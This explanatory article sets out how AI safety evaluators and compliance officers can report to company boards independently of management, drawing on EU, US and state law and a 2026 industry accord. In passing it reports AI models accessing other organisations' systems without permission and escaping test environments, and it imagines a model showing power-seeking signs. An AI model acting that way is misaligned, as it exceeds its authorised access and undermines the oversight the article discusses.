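# Independent oversight of AI safety compliance: reporting lines to the board and whether they withstand management pressure

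## What does it mean for safety oversight to be independent of management?

Oversight of AI safety compliance is independent when someone other than a company's executives checks whether the company follows the law and its own safety rules, and reports the findings to the people who supervise those executives. This independence matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published safety rules that tie a model's release to tests of its capabilities. Their own employees run many of these tests, and those employees usually work for the executives whose plans a bad result would delay.

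In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) writes that the people who build a model often evaluate it too. Because they want to release it quickly, they may play down a worrying result, perhaps without noticing. A pause is also very expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett recommends borrowing from older industries, where companies have long let certain employees report to the board of directors without going through the executives.

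### Who does what in a company

Management is the chief executive and the other executives who run the company day to day. The board consists of the directors who appoint and supervise management and carry final legal responsibility for the company. It sets the company's aims, decides how much risk the company may take, and leaves the rest to management. But the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) notes in its paper on the subject that in some countries the chief executive may sit on the board and even chair it. This makes it important to have independent directors, who are not employees and have no tie to the company judged likely to sway their decisions.

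A board usually delegates audit, risk, pay or (in some AI companies) safety to small committees of directors. Directors from outside management work part time and see little of the company directly, so they depend on what the executives tell them. Schuett observes that executives may tell directors what they think the directors want to hear. The directors are therefore responsible for risks that the executives know more about, which economists call a principal-agent problem.

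Companies use four kinds of checking to narrow that gap, and people outside the field often run them together:

- Compliance asks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. The person in charge is the compliance officer.
- Risk management asks what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.
- Internal audit tests whether the company's controls, including the work of the compliance and risk staff, do what management claims, and reports the results to the board.
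- Outside audit puts similar questions, but the auditor belongs to another organisation.

Schuett illustrates the difference between risk management and internal audit with a chief risk officer who tells the board how large a risk is and a head of internal audit who tells the same board how far it can trust that estimate. The head of internal audit might report that the method behind the estimate is flawed.

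The term "internal audit" causes confusion in AI because researchers often apply it to any test that a company runs on its own model. In corporate governance, it refers only to a unit that is independent of management and reports to the board. A team of engineers who test their own model for weaknesses is therefore not an internal audit function, however good their work.

Outside audit is still further removed from management, but it may examine less of the company. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside evaluators mostly examined particular capabilities and safeguards, and found little evidence that anyone was checking how the company as a whole was run. Six companies have since promised outside audits in the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge of 29 September 2026.

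### The three lines model

The three lines model is the usual way to describe these roles. It groups people by what they do about risk. Banks and their regulators used early versions, called the "three lines of defence", and the IIA made the model known worldwide. The IIA replaced its earlier paper on the model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that the new paper keeps the core structure.

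The first line is the people who make and deliver the product, and who are responsible for managing its risks. In an AI company, this would be the team that trains a model and builds the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests.

The second line, which includes compliance and risk staff, supplies expertise and monitors and challenges the first line. An AI example would be a safety team that decides how well a model must resist misuse before release and checks that the training team ran the required tests and read the results correctly.

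Internal audit, the third line, gives the board evidence-backed assurance that controls are adequate and working. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors at an AI company could check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves, whether the company's monitoring would catch misuse or theft of a model, and whether the approvals required for a release are real.

The boundary that matters for independence is between the second line (risk and compliance) and the third (internal audit). The IIA allows compliance and risk officers to report directly to the board, and some financial regulators require it. But in a paper it has since replaced, the IIA said second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge are part of management's decisions. Internal auditors maintain their independence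 by not making such decisions and by declining to give assurance on work they were recently responsible for.

Gomez and colleagues blur this boundary a little when they call internal audit "a management function", but the disagreement seems to be mostly about wording, because they too have internal audit report directly to the board. The boundary matters in practice for AI companies because a safety team that helps decide whether a model is ready may later have to criticise a decision it took part in, even if it reports directly to the board.

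### Functional and administrative reporting lines

A reporting line formally sets whom someone answers to. Many people have two. The functional line covers the substance of their work, their appointment and their pay. The administrative line covers daily matters such as leave, equipment and office space. The standard advice is for a head of internal audit to report functionally to the board or its audit committee and administratively to the chief executive. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors in Britain gives this advice in much the same words as its counterparts elsewhere.

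IIA-Australia's 2021 *Factsheet* on reporting lines describes what functional and administrative reporting cover. Under functional reporting, the audit committee endorses the work plan, reads the results, has a say in appointing, removing and appraising the head of audit, and regularly meets that person without executives present. Administrative reporting includes human resources, computers and the annual budget.

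Placing the budget under administrative reporting can weaken independence, because an executive who cannot change the audit plan can still underfund it. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) give the board approval of both the budget and the plan, which is safer, though they still call for each company to describe its process for approving budgets under administrative reporting. Judging an officer's independence therefore requires knowing who decides the officer's hiring and pay, the budget and the audit plan, not just how the reporting lines are labelled.

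IIA-Australia advises against having auditors report administratively to the chief financial officer or the chief operating officer, because auditors spend much of their time examining those executives' departments. By the same reasoning, it would be a poor choice to have the people who test models report administratively to the executive in charge of launching them.

### Four ways to blunt a safety report

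A safety report here means any finding, warning or complaint that a model, practice or decision falls short of the company's safety rules. Management pressure is anything executives do to soften, delay or hide such a report, or to punish whoever made it. It takes four main forms.

IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* (2026) lists executives changing audit reports and filtering messages to the audit committee among the obstacles that heads of audit face. The altered text need not be false. If "the model fails the threshold" becomes "the model is close to the threshold and work continues", a director who reads only the second version has no reason to ask questions. Ordinary good practice gives executives an opportunity to do this, because the IIA requires heads of audit to coordinate their communications to the board with senior management. There are good reasons for the requirement, such as that executives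 may spot an error, but it can also let them see a criticism before the directors do.

Executives can delay oversight by postponing meetings or responding slowly to findings. A two-week delay is only an irritation in most companies, but before a product launch it may be enough to hold a report until after the release, when it can no longer inform the decision to launch.

**Budget restrictions** take effect before any report exists. An evaluator without staff or computing time cannot run the test that would have revealed a problem. Refusing access to documents and systems, which IIA-Australia also lists, has much the same effect. Budget restrictions are probably the hardest of the four forms for a board to notice, because the directors would have to realize that a report was never written.

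**Career.** In Schuett's hypothetical example, an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but a research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Open threats may not be the usual form of pressure. IIA-Australia lists among the causes of interference a "pliable" head of audit and one who values good working relations above independence. Someone whose bonus and promotion depend on an executive can infer which findings that executive would prefer without being threatened.

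### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model on Friday. Its safety rules require any model it releases to refuse at least 99 per cent of test requests for help making a dangerous pathogen. On Tuesday, an evaluator finds that the model refuses 94 per cent.

**She answers to the product head.** She sends him the result. He can change it, because he writes the summary that goes to the chief executive, and he may put the 94 per cent in an appendix. He can delay it until the following Monday by asking her to repeat the test on a larger sample, which is a reasonable request. He can punish her, because he sets her bonus and decides what she works on next. He also pays for the computing time that the repeat would need. If the result does reach the chief executive, the chief executive can change it, delay it or punish her in the same ways. The directors learn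 of the failure only if the product head or the chief executive chooses to tell them.

**She also has a secondary line to the board.** Her job is the same, except that the company's rules now let her write to the chair of the board's safety committee. The product head cannot edit or block her message, but he can send his own account beside it, and part-time directors must then choose between two versions of a technical dispute. Her message can still be delayed. She may hesitate for a day, hoping to persuade him first. The committee may not be due to meet for three weeks, and if the person who keeps its agenda works for the chief executive, an urgent item can be left until then. The product head can also still punish her, because he appraises her and sets her pay. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors warns that under dual reporting lines independence can disappear even when it appears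 to be in place on paper. That would happen here if she decided that the message was not worth her job.

**A board committee appoints and pays her superior.** She now works for a head of safety testing whom only the committee can hire, pay or dismiss. The product head can no longer rewrite her finding, only dispute it in a written reply, and he has no say over her bonus. The chief executive cannot remove her superior for passing the finding on. Less obvious pressures remain. Her superior can soften the report, withhold it, or give her a poor review for being difficult, so she depends on that one person's character and on whether the committee ever speaks to her directly. The product head can slow a repeat test by withholding access to the model. The chief executive can cut next year's budget unless the committee must approve that too. If the chief executive also chairs the board and chose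 the committee's members, much of her independence from management is nominal.

### Access, protection and power

Under all three arrangements, the company can still release the model on Friday. People use "independent" in at least three senses, and the evaluator has become independent in only two of them.

Access is the ability to report to the directors without management's permission. The secondary reporting line gave her that access. Heads of internal audit usually get it through private sessions with the board, which the IIA recommends holding at least once a year and regards as leading practice when held quarterly. Neither schedule would help with a launch three days away, so safety staff also need a way to reach a director between meetings.

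Protection means that management cannot use pay, budget or dismissal against the person who reports. She gained some of this protection when the committee took over appointing her superior and setting that person's pay, though her superior is better protected than she is.

Power is the authority to stop a release. Internal auditors lack it by design, because an auditor who decided on launches would have to audit their own decisions. Management holds this authority, subject to the board, which can overrule the chief executive or appoint another. The board can also delegate it to a committee or a single officer. The wording of the rule then matters a great deal, because it determines what happens if the committee has not met by the launch date. The launch is blocked if the rule requires the committee's approval, but goes ahead if the rule only lets the committee object.

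An overseer can have power, access to information or protection from removal without having the other two. A committee with the power to halt any launch may never learn of a reason to do so if executives write its briefings. If a safety officer can block a release but has no protection from removal, the chief executive can appoint a more agreeable replacement.

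## What powers, protection and resources does an independent compliance officer need?

The evaluator in the example was only as independent as her superior, the head of safety testing, and much about that person's job was still undecided, including the budget and access to the model. Lawmakers have had to settle such details for compliance officers in other fields, but no single law covers them all, so a company that wants an independent safety officer would have to borrow from several.

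### Four legal models

The EU's Digital Services Act governs how online platforms deal with illegal content and wider harms to society. Article 41, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces in full, requires the largest platforms and search engines to set up a compliance function of one or more officers who work independently of the people running the service. *DSA Recital 99*, part of the law's preamble, justifies this requirement by the complexity of the platforms' systems and the risks they pose to society. The same reasons would equally justify having such officers at frontier AI developers.

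The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks whether the organisation handles personal data lawfully. Article 38 covers the officer's position, and Article 39 covers the officer's tasks.

In the United States, federal judges consult the Sentencing Guidelines when they fine a company for a crime. Section 8B2.1 describes a compliance program that can earn a lower fine, an approach the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) calls "carrot and stick". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is more detailed and lists questions prosecutors may ask a company before deciding whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. Legal 500's *What Prosecutors Look For In A Customs Compliance Program* (2026) still treats the 2024 document as the current standard.

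The European laws impose duties on companies. The American texts mostly affect what happens to a company after someone has broken the law.

| | Digital Services Act, Article 41 | GDPR, Articles 38 and 39 | Sentencing Guidelines, section 8B2.1 | What US prosecutors may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Management body ensures that the head is a qualified, independent senior manager | The organisation appoints | The organisation assigns the role | Is the officer experienced and qualified? |
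| Pay and appraisal | No rule | No penalty for doing the job | No rule | How does pay compare with other departments? Who reviews performance? |
| Dismissal | Only with the management body's prior approval | Never for doing the job | No rule | How high is staff turnover? |
| Reporting line | Directly to the management body | Directly to the highest management level | To senior executives and, as appropriate, the board, with direct access to the board | Is there a direct line to the directors? |
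| Meetings without executives | No rule | No rule | No rule | Does the board hold private sessions? |
| Records and systems | No specific rule | Access to personal data and processing operations | No specific rule | Does anything limit or delay access to data? |
| Budget and staff | "Sufficient" | "Necessary" | "Adequate" | Has the company refused requests, and why? |
| Power to stop a decision | May warn | Monitors and advises | "Appropriate authority" | Have concerns ever stopped or changed a deal? |
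| Other duties | Separate from operations | None that create a conflict of interest | No rule | Does the officer hold other roles? |

### Appointment, pay and dismissal

Article 41 protects the head of compliance by requiring the management body to approve any removal beforehand, whatever the reason. But the clause covers only removal, so a chief executive who cannot dismiss the head may still be able to freeze that person's pay. It also covers only the head, not the officers who do most of the testing.

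The GDPR bars an employer from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for performing the officer's tasks. "Penalise" is broad enough that it could cover withholding a bonus or promotion. But the protection applies only if the officer's work is the reason for the dismissal or penalty, and an employer can usually cite a different reason.

Wiggin's *Court of Justice of European Union rules on national laws* describes a German case of this kind. In July 2018 the company Leistritz gave notice to its head of legal affairs, who was also its data protection officer, saying it was restructuring and would outsource her roles. German law allowed the company to dismiss a data protection officer only for just cause, and the German courts held that a restructuring was not just cause. Leistritz appealed, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

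In *Leistritz* (2022), the CJEU held that a country may give its data protection officers this stronger protection, as long as it does not undermine the aims of the GDPR. According to Conventus Law's summary, the court reasoned that the GDPR protects the officer's functional independence and does not govern the employment relationship as a whole. The officer's protection against the restructuring therefore came from German law. In a country without such a rule, an employer might lawfully remove the officer as part of a genuine departmental reorganisation.

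This gap would matter at an AI company, where teams merge and split often. The company could remove its head of safety testing by merging testing into the product group, without mentioning an unwelcome report. Under the Article 41 model, it would still need approval for the removal. Combining the two European rules would therefore protect the officer better than either does alone, particularly if independent directors gave the approval.

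Protection from dismissal must have some limit, because an officer whom nobody can remove is not accountable. *Dismissal Of The Data Protection Officer From Office* (Marceau, 2023) explains that an employer must still be able to remove an officer who lacks the qualifications or fails to perform the duties.

None of the four texts lets directors choose the officer over the chief executive's objection. This may be the larger omission, because if the chief executive picks someone agreeable, strong protection against dismissal keeps that person in the job.

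### Reporting lines and private meetings

Both European laws require a direct reporting line, but neither clearly requires it to reach anyone outside management. The "management body" in Article 41 has "supervisory and managerial functions", so it can include the people who run the company. Under the recital, the head of compliance simply reports to "the management". The GDPR requires a line to the "highest management level", which could be the chief executive. Taïeb notes in *Determining the reporting line of the DPO* that the regulation gives no guidance on what kind of line is enough, and that organisations are free to arrange it as they see fit. In the invented example, a safety officer with only this access would have to take her complaint about the launch to the person who wanted to launch.

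The American wording is better on this point. Section 8B2.1, as published by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2010), gives whoever runs the compliance program direct access to the "governing authority" (in most companies, the board) or a suitable subgroup, such as a board committee. But it requires reports to the board only "as appropriate", so the officer's regular reports may still go mainly to senior executives.

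Another part of the guidelines, section 8C2.5, links the size of a fine to the reporting line. A judge works out a base fine and multiplies it by a range that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at five points, which gives a fine of between one and two times the base. An effective compliance program takes off three points, which lowers the range to between 0.4 and 0.8 times the base. If the base fine were $100 million and nothing else affected the score, the program would reduce the fine from $100–200 million to $40–80 million.

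A company normally loses this reduction if senior executives took part in the crime. It can keep it if four conditions hold:

- The people who run the compliance program have a direct obligation to report to the board or a board committee.
- The program detected the offence before outsiders did, or were likely to.
- The company promptly reported it to the authorities.
- Nobody who ran the program took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it.

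The first condition requires the officer to have express authority to speak to the directors personally, promptly about any suspected crime and at least once a year about how well the program works. This is a sensible design for AI safety too, because it makes the direct line most valuable to the company when executives are the problem. However, the guidelines apply only after a conviction, and a company that breaks its own safety rules has not necessarily committed a crime.

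Only the Justice Department's questions cover who attends when the compliance officer meets directors. Prosecutors may ask whether directors have held private sessions with compliance staff, how often they meet, and whether senior managers attend. An officer will probably speak more diplomatically to directors when the chief executive is present. Auditors' professional standards treat private sessions as routine, so it is odd that the European laws omit them.

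### Access to records and systems

The GDPR has the clearest rule on access. The organisation must give the data protection officer access to personal data and processing operations, so the officer can look at what it does with the data instead of relying on a department's description.

For an AI safety officer, the equivalent would be access to the model itself, its full test results and the incident records. In the invented case, the officer would need to see the individual requests that the model failed to refuse, because she could not tell from the 94 per cent figure alone whether the failures were trivial or gave real help with a pathogen. She would also need the power to run further tests without the product head's permission.

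Article 41 contains no comparable clause. It gives compliance officers "sufficient authority", access to the management body and the task of monitoring compliance, which they could hardly do without data. An officer in a dispute with an engineering team would probably still prefer an explicit right to that data.

Prosecutors may ask whether compliance staff can reach the relevant data in reasonable time, and what the company is doing about any obstacles. The timing condition is worth copying for AI safety officers, because without it an officer who receives test results a week after the release would still count as having had access to them.

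The 2024 revision of the guidance also added questions about AI, as a Justice Department official announced in the speech that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance* reprints. Prosecutors may now ask:

- whether the company manages AI risks as part of its general risk management;
- whether controls ensure that people use the technology only for its intended purposes;
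- what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess it;
- how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values.

These questions concern compliance with criminal law and the company's code of conduct, so they suit a bank that uses AI to screen customers better than a company that trains frontier models. A frontier developer could answer them all well without having tested whether its model helps people build weapons.

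### Budget and headcount

Requirements for "sufficient", "necessary" or "adequate" resources are hard to enforce because none of the laws specifies an amount or states who decides when the officer and the finance department disagree. But Article 41 makes the management body responsible for ensuring adequate resources for managing the platform's risks, so its members cannot easily blame a subordinate for a shortage.

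Two of the prosecutors' questions are more useful. One is whether the company has refused compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds. This gives the company a reason to record refusals, and directors could read that record too. The other is whether there is an imbalance between the technology a company uses to pursue business and what it uses to detect risks. At an AI company, the comparison would have to include computing power.

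Some people in the profession want firmer rules. ACC Docket's *An Open Letter to the US Department of Justice Criminal Division* accepts that general questions suit companies of different sizes, but asks the department to be more prescriptive about compliance officers' autonomy and resources because it keeps catching so many companies in systemic corruption. The U.S. Department of Justice has avoided a rigid formula because it judges each company by its size and risks. That objection seems weaker for frontier developers, which are few and have similar products and very large budgets. An outsider could at least check, for example, whether a developer had set aside a required minimum share of computing power for safety tests.

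The best evidence on how general wording works in practice comes from data protection officers. In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities questioned officers and their organisations and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, reported the results in January 2024. Most officers said that they had the skills they needed, that nobody instructed them how to do their job, and that their organisations consulted them in most cases. But the Board also listed recurring problems, including insufficient resources, conflicts of interest and a lack of reporting to the highest management.

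The favourable answers deserve some caution because officers and their employers were describing themselves to the regulator that can fine them. The shortages they admitted are more convincing for the same reason. Five years after the GDPR took effect, some officers apparently still lacked the resources to which they had a legal right.

American companies cannot be sure that prosecutors will ask the questions at all. Appel (2026), in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*, reports that A. Tysen Duva, the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, called it critically important for boards and executives to approve ample resources for compliance. The same week, Jaeger (2026) reported in *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* that the cases, counted by the advocacy group Public Citizen, included criminal investigations, lawsuits and earlier settlements. A chief financial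 officer who reads both articles may conclude that underfunding the compliance department is a fairly safe way to save money.

### Advice or a veto

None of the four texts expressly lets the officer stop a decision. Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)* describes an officer who monitors and advises but cannot issue instructions. Under Article 41, the head of compliance may raise concerns and warn the management body, which remains responsible for the decision.

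Article 41 gives compliance officers the task of "ensuring" that the platform takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has identified. They cannot ensure this without the power to order those measures, which the article does not give them. An AI company that copied this wording could end up with a safety officer who takes the blame for launches she advised against.

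Advice can still influence decisions. Prosecutors may ask for examples of deals that a company stopped, changed or examined more closely because of compliance concerns. Directors could ask the same about model releases. If no concern has ever changed a release, there may have been no serious problems to raise, but it is more likely that management can easily ignore the safety officer.

The argument for a veto is stronger in AI than in data protection, because a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot get them back. But with a veto, the officer would later have to judge her own decisions, and the chief executive would have more reason to replace her.

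A temporary hold would avoid some of this. The officer could suspend a release for, say, 72 hours while the directors on the board committee meet and decide. In the example, Friday's launch would move to Monday unless the directors extended the hold, and the officer would not have approved anything.

### Duties that conflict with the role

The GDPR lets a data protection officer do other work if it does not create a conflict of interest. The CJEU explained what counts as a conflict in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023). According to Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on DPO conflicts of interest under the GDPR*, the officer in that case also chaired the works council, the elected body that represents a German company's employees. X-FAB and several related companies dismissed him as data protection officer with immediate effect at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority, and he sued.

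Hunton's *CJEU clarifies rules on conflict of interest in relation to DPO role* reports that, under the CJEU's test, a data protection officer may not hold another job that involves determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the officer would then have to check their own decisions. National courts apply the test case by case and take account of how the company is organised. Germany's Federal Labour Court later decided that chairing the works council was incompatible with the role.

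By analogy, an AI safety officer could advise on a model's safeguards but should not select them or set the release date. Bonuses tied to release dates would create a similar problem even if the officer had no other duties. It is harder to decide whether the officer should write the safety rules, because the officer probably understands them better than anyone, but someone who wrote a threshold may be slow to notice that it is too lenient.

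The X-FAB case also shows that a rule meant to protect independence can end an officer's appointment. In that case the conflict of interest was real, and a regulator had raised it. But an executive who wanted a safety officer gone could assign her product work and later cite the conflict of interest as grounds for removing her. Requiring directors to approve any additional duties would make that harder.

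### Should compliance sit under the general counsel?

The general counsel is a company's chief lawyer and usually reports to the chief executive. Many companies have placed compliance in the legal department, and American authorities have not agreed on whether they should. National Law Review's *DOJ releases detailed criteria evaluating compliance programs* noted that the original Justice Department guidance did not address whether the compliance officer could report to the general counsel or be the same person. The inspector general of the US health department has long insisted that the compliance officer be a senior manager separate from, and not subordinate to, the general counsel. The Justice Department's 2024 guidance lists the legal department as one possible home for compliance and has prosecutors ask why the company chose its structure.

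Combining the roles of compliance officer and general counsel has practical advantages. The general counsel already attends the meetings where executives make important decisions. Employees may also speak more frankly when the conversation is protected by legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. A small company may not have enough work for two people.

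The case for separating the compliance officer from the general counsel is that their jobs conflict. A general counsel defends the company, which can mean limiting what people put in writing and who sees it, while a compliance officer needs to record problems and make sure the directors see them. If a test result could later become evidence in a lawsuit, a lawyer has good professional reasons to recommend caution just when the board most needs a plain account.

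For AI safety, it seems better to separate the safety officer from the legal department. Most disputes will be about evaluations and safeguards, where lawyers have no special expertise, and confidentiality could keep findings from the regulators and outside auditors who need them. The safety officer will still need legal advice, but can get it without reporting to the lawyer who gives it.

### The cost of distance

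An officer who has too little contact with management may learn of decisions after everyone else. If the head of safety testing deals only with the board committee, she might first hear about a new model when its launch appears on the committee's agenda. By then the company has chosen the safeguards and told its customers the date. An objection that could have been resolved in an afternoon three months earlier would now delay the launch, and the directors will be under pressure to overrule it. Colleagues may also stop confiding in someone who is known mainly for reporting them.

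The laws recognise this danger to some extent. Article 38 of the GDPR requires the organisation to involve the data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in all issues that concern personal data. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act makes the head of compliance a senior manager, so they should at least hear what other senior managers are planning. Prosecutors may ask what part compliance staff played in a company's strategic and operational decisions.

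All three assume that the officer can take part in discussions without taking part in the decisions. The *X-FAB* test suggests that the officer may attend, read the papers and object, while someone else decides what to build and when to release it. An AI company could give its safety officer a non-voting seat at every launch meeting, from the start of training onwards, and have the board committee control her pay and dismissal. Keeping her out of the decisions will be difficult in a small team working towards a deadline.

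## What do laws and pledges require of AI companies?

The rules for frontier AI developers are newer than the laws on platforms and personal data, and most are vaguer about who reports to whom. The most detailed set is European, but companies can decline to sign it. California and New York bind the largest developers by law but let each company design its own reporting lines. The White House Accord includes an explicit promise of an independent board committee, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

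### Commitment 8 of the European code

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that the leading developers passed some time ago. Companies must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not specify who inside the company does this work or whom they report to.

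The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills that gap. Commitment 8 of its Safety and Security chapter divides the work into four responsibilities and describes who could hold each:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. It goes to a committee of the directors who supervise management, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
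- **Ownership** means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. It goes to the executives whose departments create the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, and to the managers under them.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking on them, which includes carrying out risk assessments. It goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
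- **Assurance** means telling the supervising directors whether the whole process is adequate. It goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, backed by an audit unit or its equivalent and, where appropriate, by outside auditors.

This is nearly the same as the three lines model, but with different names. The owners are the first line, support and monitoring the second, and assurance the third, and the board committee is above all three.

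If her company followed this pattern, the evaluator in the invented pathogen test case could not work for the product head, because risk assessment belongs to an executive who does not run products. That would remove the worst of the pressure on her, but the executive she worked for could still answer to the chief executive. Commitment 8 gives a reporting line to the directors only to whoever provides assurance, so her 94 per cent figure would reach them through management unless an internal auditor found it in time.

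The Code also leaves companies considerable discretion. It presumes that the pattern above is sufficient, but a company may choose another that suits its structure. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single director. Commitment 8 does not cover how a company appoints, pays or dismisses the people who hold these responsibilities, or whether they meet directors without executives present. Another part of the Code has companies proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but it does not require anyone independent of management to make that judgement.

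Commitment 8 is better on resources. It lists staff, money, access to information and computing power, and it requires the company's governing bodies to oversee how much of each the risk staff receive. The older compliance laws don't mention computing power. Like those laws, Commitment 8 sets no minimum amount.

The last part of Commitment 8 asks companies to promote a healthy "risk culture". In its examples, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions about risk, and people who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to do so without bias. Anonymous surveys also find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and the company does not retaliate against those who take them to the authorities. A company does not have to show all of these signs. The surveys may be the most useful, because they could reveal management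 pressure that does not show up in altered reports or missed meetings. Directors would have to see the results themselves, though, and the Code does not require that.

### Who signed the Code, and how the Commission can enforce it

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The chip maker Nvidia was not on the Commission's first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

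The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

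These fines punish breaches of the Act. To fine a company that signed the Code but never set up an oversight committee, the Commission would probably have to show that the company had failed in a legal duty, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk. It could use the missing committee as evidence. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. The reporting line therefore has some indirect legal force in Europe, but a company with a poor reporting line faces little risk of a fine if there is no visible failure.

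### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework that explains how it deals with catastrophic risks, and the framework has to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. (The law also requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns.)

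SB 53 requires only a description on this point. A developer whose head of safety reports to the head of product could comply by accurately describing that arrangement. Readers of the framework would at least learn about it, and embarrassment might lead the company to adopt a better one.

The law constrains a company more once it has made a specific promise. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and failing to follow one's own published framework counts as a violation. If a framework states that the head of safety testing reports to a board committee every quarter, the company must make sure this happens. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the governance chapter vague, since a commitment without a date or a name is hard to break. The maximum penalty is also small, at 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer just over the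 revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to creating a compliance officer, because it required each developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it did not give them a reporting line to the board. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the bill rewritten. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter essay that relies on unnamed people who saw her marked-up copy, she replaced the legislature's text with wording that the news site Axios called "nearly verbatim" to SB 53. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million, instead of the $30 million the legislature had wanted.

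On this account, a developer in New York would have much the same freedom to design its own governance as one in California. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an independent auditor, although California requires them to describe how they use outside assessors. The essay describes the change in both states as a shift from mandatory safety duties to transparency requirements. The public may therefore learn who reports to whom at a developer, but neither state has specified what those reporting lines should be.

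### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

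The Accord followed a series of accidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. These accidents probably explain why such a short text includes a clause about hacking.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording. The companies agree to four "layers of controls and audits", which fit the three lines model as follows.

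| Layer | What each company promises | Place in the three lines model | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and to ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | First line, perhaps with help from the second | How well a model must perform before release |
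| 2. Internal team | To "empower" a team that ensures the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Second line or internal audit | Whether the team answers to management |
| 3. Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Outside the company, so beyond the three lines | Who qualifies, and what they may see |
| 4. Board committee | To designate an independent committee of directors that oversees the other layers, receives their reports and ensures that someone fixes the problems | The board | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

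The second layer is the hardest to classify. The fourth layer mentions "internal and external auditors and evaluators", so the drafters seem to have had internal audit in mind. Yet the team must also ensure that someone fixes the problems, a job that internal auditors normally leave to management. The text also lets a company put the team under the executive who runs the controls.

The fourth layer is stronger than it may look, because the Accord has the board committee receive reports from "the teams operating the controls" as well as from the provider of assurance. Under Commitment 8, only the provider has a reporting line to the directors. If the evaluator's company had signed the Accord and followed it literally, her team's finding would routinely go to the committee. The Accord does not specify whether the product head could rewrite the report first, or whether the committee must receive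 it before the launch.

### Omissions

The text fits on one page, so it was bound to leave things out. Some of the gaps affect independence directly.

Nobody has defined "independent". A commentary on the legal website Mondaq notes that the Accord sets no standards for the auditor's independence, qualifications or methods, and that an evaluator the company hires and pays is different from one an outside body appoints. The term is also undefined for the board committee, so a director who is an old friend of the chief executive, or whose fund has invested in the company, might count as independent at one company and not at another.

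The committee has no stated power to halt a release. It must ensure that problems are "remediated", but a company could launch first and fix them later without breaking its commitment.

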